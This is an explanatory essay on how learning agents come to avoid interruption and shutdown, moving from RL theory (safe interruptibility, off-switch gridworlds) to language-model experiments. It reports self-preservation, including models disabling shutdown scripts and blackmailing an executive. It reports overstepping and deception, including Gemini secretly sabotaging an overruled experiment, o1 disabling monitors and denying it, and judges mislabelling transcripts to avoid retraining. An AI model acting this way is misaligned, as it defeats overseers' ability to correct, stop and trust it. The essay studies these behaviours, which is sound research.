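Suppose a delivery robot starts each trip at a junction. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every move. The short route takes two moves, one into a corridor and one out of it to the delivery point, so an uninterrupted trip is worth 8. The long route avoids the corridor and takes four moves, so it is worth 6. On half the trips through the corridor, a supervisor replaces the robot's second move with a stop, which ends the trip with no delivery and no further loss.

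The robot uses temporal-difference learning to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that follows action *a* in state *s*. In the corridor, "forward" is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and "stop" is worth 0. Entering the corridor is worth −1 for the move plus the value of what comes next, which learning rules estimate in different ways.

On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour the learner actually follows. Off-policy learning uses the same experience to estimate the value of a different behaviour, usually the best one available. The standard on-policy rule is Sarsa, whose name lists what it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. The standard off-policy rule is Q-learning. After a reward *r* and a move to state *s′*, they adjust the old estimate towards these targets:

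Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that comes next

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a), the value of the best action in s′

With γ = 1, Sarsa averages over the two actions taken in the corridor and values the short route at −1 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. Q-learning counts only the better action and values the route at −1 + 9 = 8.

| Learning rule | Value of the short route | Value of the long route | Route the robot learns to take |
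|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 3.5 | 6 | Long |
| Q-learning | 8 | 6 | Short |

The Sarsa robot has learned to go around its supervisor. It would keep using the corridor only if the supervisor stopped fewer than two trips in nine. The Q-learning robot uses the corridor however often the supervisor stops it, and earns an average of 3.5 when the detour would earn 6. It fails to avoid the supervisor because its estimate of 8 for the corridor is wrong as a forecast of the next trip.

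The result also depends on what the robot records. In this example, when the supervisor stops the robot, it records the action as "stop". If it instead recorded that it had gone forward and received nothing, the supervisor's action would look like a property of the corridor, such as a slippery floor. "Forward" would then be worth only 4.5 on average. Q-learning would value the short route at 3.5 too, and the robot would take the detour.

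### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines safe interruptibility, the property that the Q-learning robot has. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The designers want the robot to prefer the outdoor work. But the robot earns nothing when it is shut down, so outdoor work averages only 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors.

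Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. Let π be the agent's ordinary policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π_INT be the behaviour that an interruption imposes, such as standing still. The agent then follows the mixture

θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

where I is the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button, and θ limits how reliably the interruption takes effect.

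The definition compares two values at each moment of a history that includes interruptions. V* is the value of acting optimally from then on, and V_π is the value of following the learned policy from then on, both without further interruptions. A learner is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and

V* − V_π → 0

A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time approach zero. Interruptions may bias the agent for a while, but it must eventually act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

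This excludes the policy that earns the most reward under interruption. In the corridor, that policy takes the long route, which earns 2 less than the short one when there is no supervisor, and the difference never shrinks. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change. When it updates its estimates, it draws the next action from its own policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed. The corridor robot would then use the value of "forward" in its update even after a stop.

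The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state again and again. Interruptions can prevent this exploration. If the supervisor stopped every trip in the corridor, the robot would never discover what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions early in training, and fewer as training continues.

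In one of their schedules, the agent's probability of exploring at random and its probability of ignoring an interruption are both proportional to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of times it has visited the state. If both constants of proportionality are 1, the agent ignores one interruption in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. The chance of a random move that no interruption blocks is then about 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops making such moves. If both probabilities shrank as 1/n, the corresponding sum, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, would stay below 1.65, and the agent might stop exploring too soon.

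An emergency button that fails one time in ten is hard to accept. The failures are unnecessary if the supervisor already lets enough trips through, as in the corridor example.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that great ability alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapts the definition to several agents that learn at once.

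A simpler proposal is to switch off learning whenever someone presses the button, so the agent never learns from the lost reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) argues that if this amounts to ending the trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial. It proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps acting and collecting reward as if nothing had happened.

Scheduled interruptions remain a problem for agents designed to act as if no interruption will come. If a robot has to stop at two o'clock every night, its owner wants it to accept the stop and also to put down what it is carrying beforehand. An agent that ignores future interruptions loses the harmful feedforward response of avoiding its supervisor, but also the useful one of preparing for the stop. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

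### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of interruptibility. An agent moves one square at a time through a simulated warehouse. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct path to the goal runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. When the agent enters the tile, it has a 50 percent chance of being held there until the episode ends at step 100, still losing a point per step. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption.

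According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test for language-model agents, the direct path takes 8 steps and the path through the button takes 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore earns 42 on the direct path and 38 with the button. An interrupted agent ends at about −100, so the direct path averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, and an agent that maximises reward gains 67 points on average by pressing the button. Leike and colleagues also kept a hidden score that counts only episodes without an interruption, and pressing the button lowers that score by 4 points.

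The researchers trained two agents that use deep neural networks: A2C, which learns on-policy, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning. They trained each one 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on the implementation. The researchers had to change the program to learn from the action the interruption imposed rather than the one the agent had proposed. They also turned off a standard feature that adds up the rewards from several actual steps before using an estimate, because that feature makes learning partly on-policy. A developer who restored it to speed up training could bring back the avoidance without noticing.

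### When someone else changes the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Leike and colleagues were wrong to attribute their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt defined a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem plus a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action *a* occurs in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates the agent before letting it proceed, as well as one who blocks single actions.

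An agent can avoid human intervention in two ways. It can move towards situations with less oversight, for example by hiding or disabling a switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, for example by looking harmless when inspected.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms: Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that receive more reward. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that occurs, while virtual Sarsa learns from a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. Although virtual Sarsa learns on-policy, Langlois and Everitt proved that it converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores modifications. Whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on the quantity it optimises in the long run.

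In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the agent gets the option it did not choose. The average rewards in the table follow from these numbers, and the last two columns give results from versions of the off-switch world and a second gridworld.

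| Algorithm | What it learns under simulated oversight | Average reward there | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would earn an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning keeps trying to exploit the flaw in the reward, even though the supervisor catches it each time. Empirical Sarsa predicts that it will do badly in reality and chooses the simulation instead. The evolution strategy earns the most reward by behaving honestly in the simulation and cheating afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say that the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because the supervisor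 can tell from their failures that the reward is faulty.

In the whisky world, drinking the whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes most of its later moves random, so it struggles to reach a prize worth 50 points. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores the whisky's effect on its moves. No algorithm in the experiment both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky.

A designer can make the agent treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to record. If the agent records the move it intended after drinking, the stumbling counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. If it records the action a supervisor imposed, it continues to ignore the supervisor. This method works when the modification depends only on the agent's choice in the current state, but not when it depends on the policy as a whole.

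### Language models trained by reward

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, which learned to press the button, is a policy-gradient method.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models that compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. Suppose a group contains four trips from the corridor example: one undisturbed short trip with a reward of 8, one interrupted short trip with a reward of −1, and two long trips with rewards of 6 each. The average is 4.75. One short trip scores 3.25 above the average and the other 5.75 below it, for a net of −2.5, while the two long trips together net +2.5. Unless developers remove or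 correct the interrupted attempts, GRPO should therefore teach the agent to take the long route, as Sarsa does.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the gridworlds to four language models from 2025, without describing the goal or the rewards. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden score, close to the 42 of the direct path, while GPT-5-mini averaged −17.8. Qwen scored well by accident. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it and, once frozen, concluded that it must have picked the object up. A model that understood the tile might have acted differently.

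They then trained smaller Qwen models with GRPO, but on four other gridworlds, so the experiment doesn't show how reward training changes a model's response to an off switch. In the most similar gridworld, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score by 30 points only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score by 30. Before training, the models did poorly on both scores. After training, the largest reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. This is evidence that reward training can teach a language model to exploit gaps in supervision, but not that it teaches one to prevent people from stopping it.

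*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises questionnaire results from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. This training usually rewards single replies and doesn't interrupt the model mid-task, so the preference is unlikely to be a habit learned from interruptions. Models also may not act on the preferences they state. *ShutdownMod* (2026) reports that, in tests of agents carrying out tasks, the reasons models gave for continuing after a shutdown request included the unfinished task and doubts about who had sent the request.

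Robotics researchers sometimes want an agent to take interventions into account. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains a drone whose supervisor occasionally takes over. The drone carries out the supervisor's action, but the policy-gradient update uses the action the drone had proposed. This helps the drone learn to fly despite overrides. In the corridor, however, recording the proposed action instead of the executed one made even Q-learning take the detour.

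*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) trains an agent under an expert who can step in, and measures the share of runs in which the expert does. A low share could mean that the agent gave the expert no reason to intervene, or that it learned to hide its mistakes. The paper also tests the agent without the expert, which helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Habit and planning

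Trained agents can therefore come to prevent interventions in two ways. They can develop a habit of avoiding states in which they were interrupted, or they can plan with a model that represents the intervention and what they could do about it.

| | Learned habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of interruption | Repeated, and costly in reward | None, if the model has another source |
| Link from the loss to the action | A learning rule that charges the loss to earlier choices | A model of how the agent's actions affect the intervention |
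| Preventive action | One that the agent has already tried | Any that the model covers |
| Reason to act | Reward received in training | An objective that the intervention would set back |

Suppose engineers train the corridor robot with Q-learning, so that it values the short route at 8 and never avoids the supervisor. They then add a planner with a map of the building and a log of the supervisor's past stops. The planner values the short route at −1 + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5, which is less than the long route's 6, so it sends the robot the long way round. Q-learning still works as intended, but it prevents avoidance through the choice of action its update learns from, and the planner doesn't use that update.

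*Discovering Agents* (2022), a study of how to identify agents in causal models, generalises this result. When a person may override an agent's decisions, the agent usually does worse if it ignores what it knows about how the override works. Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent also plans, but it can ignore interruptions because it assumes, when planning, that none will follow. A designer would have to maintain that assumption in an agent that has read about off switches and received messages from the person who operates one.

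Deleting the supervisor from the planner's model would not change a Sarsa robot's estimate of 3.5, because that estimate does not represent the supervisor. The robot would keep avoiding the corridor until it had tried it often enough without interruption to correct the estimate.

Planning can lead an agent to avoid intervention even when its training included none, because training rarely determines exactly what the agent values. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent in a new situation where it can either accept shutdown or go on to states that it can keep revisiting. Accepting shutdown is best only if its reward is higher than the reward for each of those states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of them therefore gives a reward function under which the agent avoids shutdown. With ten such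 states, every reward function under which the agent accepts shutdown has ten counterparts under which it doesn't, so the agent accepts shutdown under at most one in eleven reward functions.

The swap changes only the rewards for states the agent never visited in training, so all eleven reward functions fit the training equally well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that using this count as a prediction assumes training is equally likely to produce each reward function consistent with good performance. Real training may favour some over others, such as simpler ones, in which case one in eleven would be the wrong estimate. The argument also assumes that the agent maximises its learned reward in the new situation rather than repeating habits from training.

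### Does acceptance of shutdown last?

An agent that accepts shutdown in tests may meet different conditions in use. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask how much conditions can change before such an agent stops accepting shutdown. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters them.

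Their first theorem covers agents that nearly maximise a known reward. Suppose every policy within a margin ε of the best one reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best one reaches a safe state in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states.

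The theorem fails if the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving at each step. It will look switched off for about a thousand steps and then resume acting. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and prove that an arbitrarily small change to the environment can make it the best policy. They therefore require a clear gap between the safe states and all others.

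The second theorem suits language models, because it concerns a fixed policy and doesn't need a reward function. It describes each situation by the model's internal representation of its input, and measures how far the situations in use differ from those in testing. For small enough changes, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1 / (1 − λ)) · (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) · (number of safe states)

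where λ is, roughly, the share of unfinished runs that continue for another step. If λ is 0.9 and there is one safe state, the multiplier is 110, so a change of 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by up to 11 percentage points. If λ is 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and a change of 0.0001 is already enough to leave no guarantee. Language models produce text in many small steps, so values of λ near 1 are realistic.

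Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to use in practice. They also count an agent as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and complies later, possibly too late. The first theorem doesn't cover an agent whose learned objective differs from the one its designers know about, and the second doesn't cover a policy that changes through further training. More capable models add to the difficulty because the better a model can tell a test from real use, the further apart its representations of the two will be, and the less a good test result guarantees.

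## How can one tell whether an AI agent is reacting or anticipating?

An agent anticipates a disturbance if it acts before the disturbance affects its task and would act differently if only its expectation changed. Early action alone is weak evidence of anticipation, because a fixed response to a cue can also come before the disturbance. Experimenters therefore change the cue, the disturbance or the expectation and check whether the action changes too. They have long done this with people and now also do it with language models.

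### Four tests

Suppose a coding agent works on a server that restarts at noon on some days. On those days a notice appears at 11:50, and the agent saves its work at 11:55. The save could be a coincidence or a fixed response to the notice, or the agent could be using a model to predict that a restart will erase unsaved work.

An experimenter can first check when the agent acts. A save at 11:55 comes too early to be a feedback response to the noon restart. But an agent that saves every ten minutes, whether or not a restart is coming, has a 50 percent chance of saving in the last five minutes before any restart. The timing is evidence of anticipation only if the agent saves more often before a restart than at the same hour on days without one.

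Another test is to withhold the disturbance by showing the agent the notice but cancelling the restart. If the agent still saves, it isn't responding to an early effect of the restart, such as a slow disk. Chrisley argues that any account of representation must allow a representation to be wrong, and in this test the agent prepares for a restart that never happens.

The experimenter can also let the restart come without a notice. If the agent no longer saves beforehand, it was relying on the notice. If it still saves, it has found another cue or is using forecast-based control, predicting the restart from a record of earlier ones.

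Lastly, an evaluator can give the agent notice of a disturbance it has never met, such as a technician replacing the disk at four. A learned response to restart notices wouldn't cover this case, but a general model of how data gets lost would. A notice that the technician will dust the disk at four is a useful comparison, because an agent that saves whenever it reads about disks would save then too.

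| Does the agent save in advance? | Feedback | Fixed response to the notice | Prediction from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, then restart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice, but no restart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restart without a notice | No | No | If earlier restarts form a pattern |
| Notice of a new kind of loss | No | No | Yes |

### Reaching against a hidden force

In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) withheld a force to find out how people adapt to it. Eight people held the handle of a robot arm and moved it to targets 10 centimetres away. The robot could push the hand off course with a force proportional to the hand's speed. It exerted no force on a hand at rest, so nobody could tell before moving whether the robot would push.

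At first the force pushed the hand off its normal straight path, and the hand hooked back towards the target at the end. Over 1,000 movements, about nine in ten of them with the force on, the paths became nearly straight again.

People might have learned to expect the force and push against it. Or they might have tensed opposing muscles to make the arm stiffer, which works like a higher gain in a feedback controller. As a rough approximation,

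sideways error = (F − F̂) / K

where F is the actual force, F̂ is the force the person expects and counteracts, and K is the stiffness of the arm. Suppose the force at first pushes the hand 4 centimetres off course. Learning to counteract three-quarters of it reduces the error to 1 centimetre, and so does making the arm four times as stiff. The difference appears when the robot unexpectedly leaves the force out. A stiff arm then goes straight, while an arm that pushes against an expected force ends up 3 centimetres off course on the other side.

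Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi found errors on the other side. The hooks reversed direction, and the errors grew with practice, which stiffening can't explain.

To test whether people had only memorised a separate force for each position and speed, the experimenters moved the task to a region where participants had never felt the force. The reversed errors appeared there too, so the learning extended beyond the cases people had practised. It carried over as a pattern of twists on the shoulder and elbow, not as a push on the hand. In the new region, one participant's paths had a correlation of 0.91 with normal paths when the robot reproduced the twists, but only 0.62 when it reproduced the original push.

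The expectation also includes timing. In *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010) trained people with a force that lagged 50 milliseconds behind the hand's speed. When the researchers withheld the force, people's errors also shifted in time.

What people learn in these experiments is less certain. If the brain learns to counteract the force, the path after the force is removed should mirror the path when it was first applied. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, tested 22 people and found that the mirror pattern was absent or much weaker than models predict. The paths were more consistent with people aiming at a shifted target, as a rower crossing a river heads for a point upstream. The rower needs to know how far the current will carry the boat, but not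 how hard it pushes at each moment. Withholding a disturbance can therefore show that a system has prepared for something, but not what its model contains.

When an agent tracks a moving target, its timing is evidence of whether it is reacting or anticipating. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to respond, a hand that only copied a target swinging once a second would trail it by a fifth of a cycle. Ishida and Sawada (2003), in *Quantitative Studies of Phase Lead Phenomena in Human Percepto-Motor Control System*, found that the hand instead moves ahead of the target when the target swings between 0.4 and 1.7 times a second. The size of the lead was close to the value that gives the smallest error when the target suddenly changes its rhythm, so the lead seems to be useful and not just a copying error. The lead doesn't prove that the brain contains a separate model of the target, since one of two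 coupled lasers can also run ahead of the other without one.

### Planning inside a language model

Experimenters can change a language model's expectation directly by altering the network's internal activity. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the network's activity represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before the model had written any of the second line. The model ended the second line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed that activity, and with "green" when they inserted the activity for "green".

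*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a simpler test and applies it to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The experimenters average a model's activity at the end of the first line, use the averages to build a "steering vector" for a group of rhymes, and add this vector to the activity at a single point, such as the line break. If the model plans ahead, the rhyme should change several words later. Steering at every word would be a poor test, because it could force the rhyme at the last moment even if the model had planned nothing.

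The same test works for answers to questions. A model that writes "an owl" may have chosen "owl" first, or it may have written "an" and then selected a noun to fit. The text is the same either way, but altering the model's activity at the question mark should change the answer only if the model had already chosen the noun.

The rhyme experiment counts against the claim by some of Rosen's successors that a language model only summarises past correlations. But the model in this experiment predicts its own next line, much as the controller of a slow water tank predicts the effect of its own heating. Evidence about whether models anticipate outside disturbances has to come from models that work as agents.

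### A shutdown announced in advance

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Chin reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7.

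*Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarises a later, larger study of thirteen models. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

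Chin reports instead that Grok 4 still interfered in about 90 percent of runs under the strengthened instruction. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, since Palisade put its instructions sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

The models that resisted shutdown were acting on an announced disturbance, which is feedforward control. They clearly pass the timing test, because a model can't disable a shutdown script after the script has shut it down, but it is harder to establish what they expected to lose.

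Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so that an earlier shutdown would prevent it from finishing. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it went straight on to the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7 percent |
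| In advance, to comply with any shutdown message | 84 percent |
| That shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100 percent |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100 percent |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100 percent |

The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance, because a run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Submitting the answers early or saving them counted as non-compliance, as did tampering with the script. An agent that saves its answers before a shutdown is anticipating the shutdown but not resisting it.

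The last row of the table is evidence against a fixed aversion to shutdown, which should appear after the task as well as during it. A model that resisted shutdown only to protect its answers would have no reason to resist after submitting them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of this version, 500 for each model. However, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

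A commenter on Google DeepMind's results objected to "ambiguity" as the explanation. The commenter thought the models recognise that staying on helps with many goals, but give this less weight than an explicit instruction. Another commenter replied that the models trying to finish their current task was enough to explain everything observed. Both explanations assume that the model connects the shutdown with a loss.

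A habit of getting around obstacles could produce the same results without any prediction. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding rewards models for doing this, and the habit would also have no obstacle to act on once the task was over. An experimenter could separate habit from prediction by changing when the shutdown is due. If only three problems remain and the shutdown is due after the tenth, the model can finish its task first. A model that predicts the shutdown's effect would leave the script alone, while one that treats every shutdown script as an obstacle would still disable it.

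### A replacement the model reads about

In its agentic misalignment study, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave each of 16 models from several developers an ordinary business task and control of a simulated company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. According to Chin, several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Instructions not to blackmail anyone or leak information made such behaviour rarer but didn't eliminate it.

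Nobody had warned the model directly, so it had to piece the evidence together from emails. The emails still pointed to one particular shutdown, so this too is feedforward control. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical explanation, in which a model refers to the task it would leave unfinished. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and it wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so".

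Kutasov and colleagues also describe how Anthropic later reduced the behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar temptations, which only lowered the average rate of misconduct in three tests from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

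Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on these tests. The Jerusalem Post reports perfect scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and later models. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests, so its score is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

A model can still anticipate a shutdown after training has lowered its blackmail rate. In one post-training sample response, the model still expects the engineers to wipe it, considers blackmail and technical ways of preserving itself, and decides to comply. Training changed how the model acted on its prediction, so a test of anticipation should also look for harmless preparation. For example, a model might write its handover notes sooner if the shutdown is at five than if it is at nine.

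### Changing the consequence

One can test more directly whether a prediction causes an action by changing only the consequence that the model expects. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

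Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of its 90 attempts. When the prompt instead said that developers would train against transcripts marked "compliant", the rate fell to 16.7 percent. When the prompt stated no consequence, the rate was 27.8 percent. The same reversal of the consequence cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 74.4 to 3.3 percent.

The transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same throughout, so the expectation of training must have caused most of the wrong labels. Retraining is also an intervention, although the prompt didn't specify whether the judge or another model would change. The experimenters chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, which may be why models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels. GPT-5.5, for example, gave wrong labels in 11.1 percent of attempts.

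### Interventions that nobody announced

In each of these experiments, the agent could learn of the coming intervention from the prompt or the emails. An agent that acted in anticipation of an unannounced intervention would be using forecast-based control. The Sarsa robot comes close, since its supervisor gives no notice, but its detour is a habit learned from repeated stops.

The clearest candidate for anticipation among language models comes from another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company, where it had objected to an experiment on another model. The project lead overruled it and restricted its permission to post messages. Gemini considered cancelling the experiment's job, but reasoned that its colleagues would notice and "would likely simply restart it". Instead, it secretly replaced the data the job needed with zeros, so that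 the experiment appeared to run normally. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models did so once in 220 combined runs.

Nobody had told Gemini they would restart a cancelled job. If its written reasoning is accurate, it forecast how people would respond to its action and chose a different action to prevent that response. The lead's earlier decisions were strong hints, though, so this case lies near the border between feedforward and forecast-based control. A version where nobody could restart the job would help confirm the explanation, because Gemini would have less reason for secrecy.

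Chin summarises tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. When strongly instructed to pursue a goal, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a system that monitored it in about 5 percent of runs. Without those instructions, it did so in less than 1 percent. These results are harder to classify as reaction or anticipation, because a monitor is a sign that someone may intervene but not that anyone has decided to.

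Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protect other models from shutdown, "often without explicit incentives". These models may still have been told about the shutdown, since a prompt can mention one without giving the model any reason to prevent it.

Some hostile behaviour towards people is reactive. Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code. He had already rejected the code, so the agent was reacting to an error.

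Experimenters could test directly for forecast-based control by stopping an agent without notice on most Friday afternoons. If the agent began to save or hide its work earlier on Fridays, including Fridays when nobody stopped it, it would be acting on the pattern. To rule out habit, they could use a new agent that knew about the earlier stops only from a log.

### Role-play, missing options and recognised tests

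A model in one of these simulations may be playing a fictional character. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Behavior improved after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which also supports this explanation.

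If this explanation is right, the threatened shutdown may prompt the model to follow a familiar plot. The blackmail could still do real harm, but how often it happened would depend more on how dramatic the scenario looked than on how much the shutdown would disrupt the model's task. An experimenter could test this by keeping the affair but making the shutdown harmless to the task, and by using a dull maintenance notice to announce a shutdown that would disrupt it.

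Critics also object that the scenarios leave the model few choices. Anthropic's researchers deliberately removed less harmful options from the blackmail study. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying the study was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. The blackmail rates are therefore a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use, but they still show that some models can connect a predicted shutdown with a way to prevent it.

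Lynch and colleagues also let the judges in the labelling experiment decline to give a label, which helps show how much the lack of options matters. Most Claude models usually declined. Wrong labels fell to 4.4 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.7 percent for Opus 4.8, but remained at 26.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fell to at most 3.3 percent when the experimenters reversed the consequence. The forced choice therefore explains many of the wrong labels, but some models still acted on the predicted training when they could have declined.

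Models may also detect that they are being tested, which can change their behaviour in either direction. According to Chin, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. In Google DeepMind's shutdown test, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes treated getting around the shutdown as possibly the real puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't comply, and in 89 percent of such runs when the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

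A model's stated reasons are only partial evidence of what caused its behaviour. When researchers asked o1 about its actions in Apollo's tests, it denied them or gave another explanation in 99 percent of cases. Reasoning written before an action may be more informative, but it can also leave out the real cause. In the wrong labels that Lynch and colleagues examined from the version with no stated consequence, no judge gave the label's likely use as its reason. The prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, so an expectation about training may have influenced some labels without appearing in the reasoning. Changing the stated consequence can reveal such an influence even when the model never mentions it.

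## How does acting on predictions go wrong?

Acting on predictions goes wrong when the model behind them is out of date, when small errors build up over a long forecast, or when the action changes the evidence for the prediction. If a precaution succeeds, the agent can't observe whether the danger was real, and a conspicuous precaution can provoke the event it is meant to prevent.

### Failure without a broken part

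A model includes only some of the variables that affect the real system. Rosen therefore treated models as closed systems and the things they describe as open ones. The omitted variables can push the real system off the predicted path even if the prediction starts from a perfect measurement.

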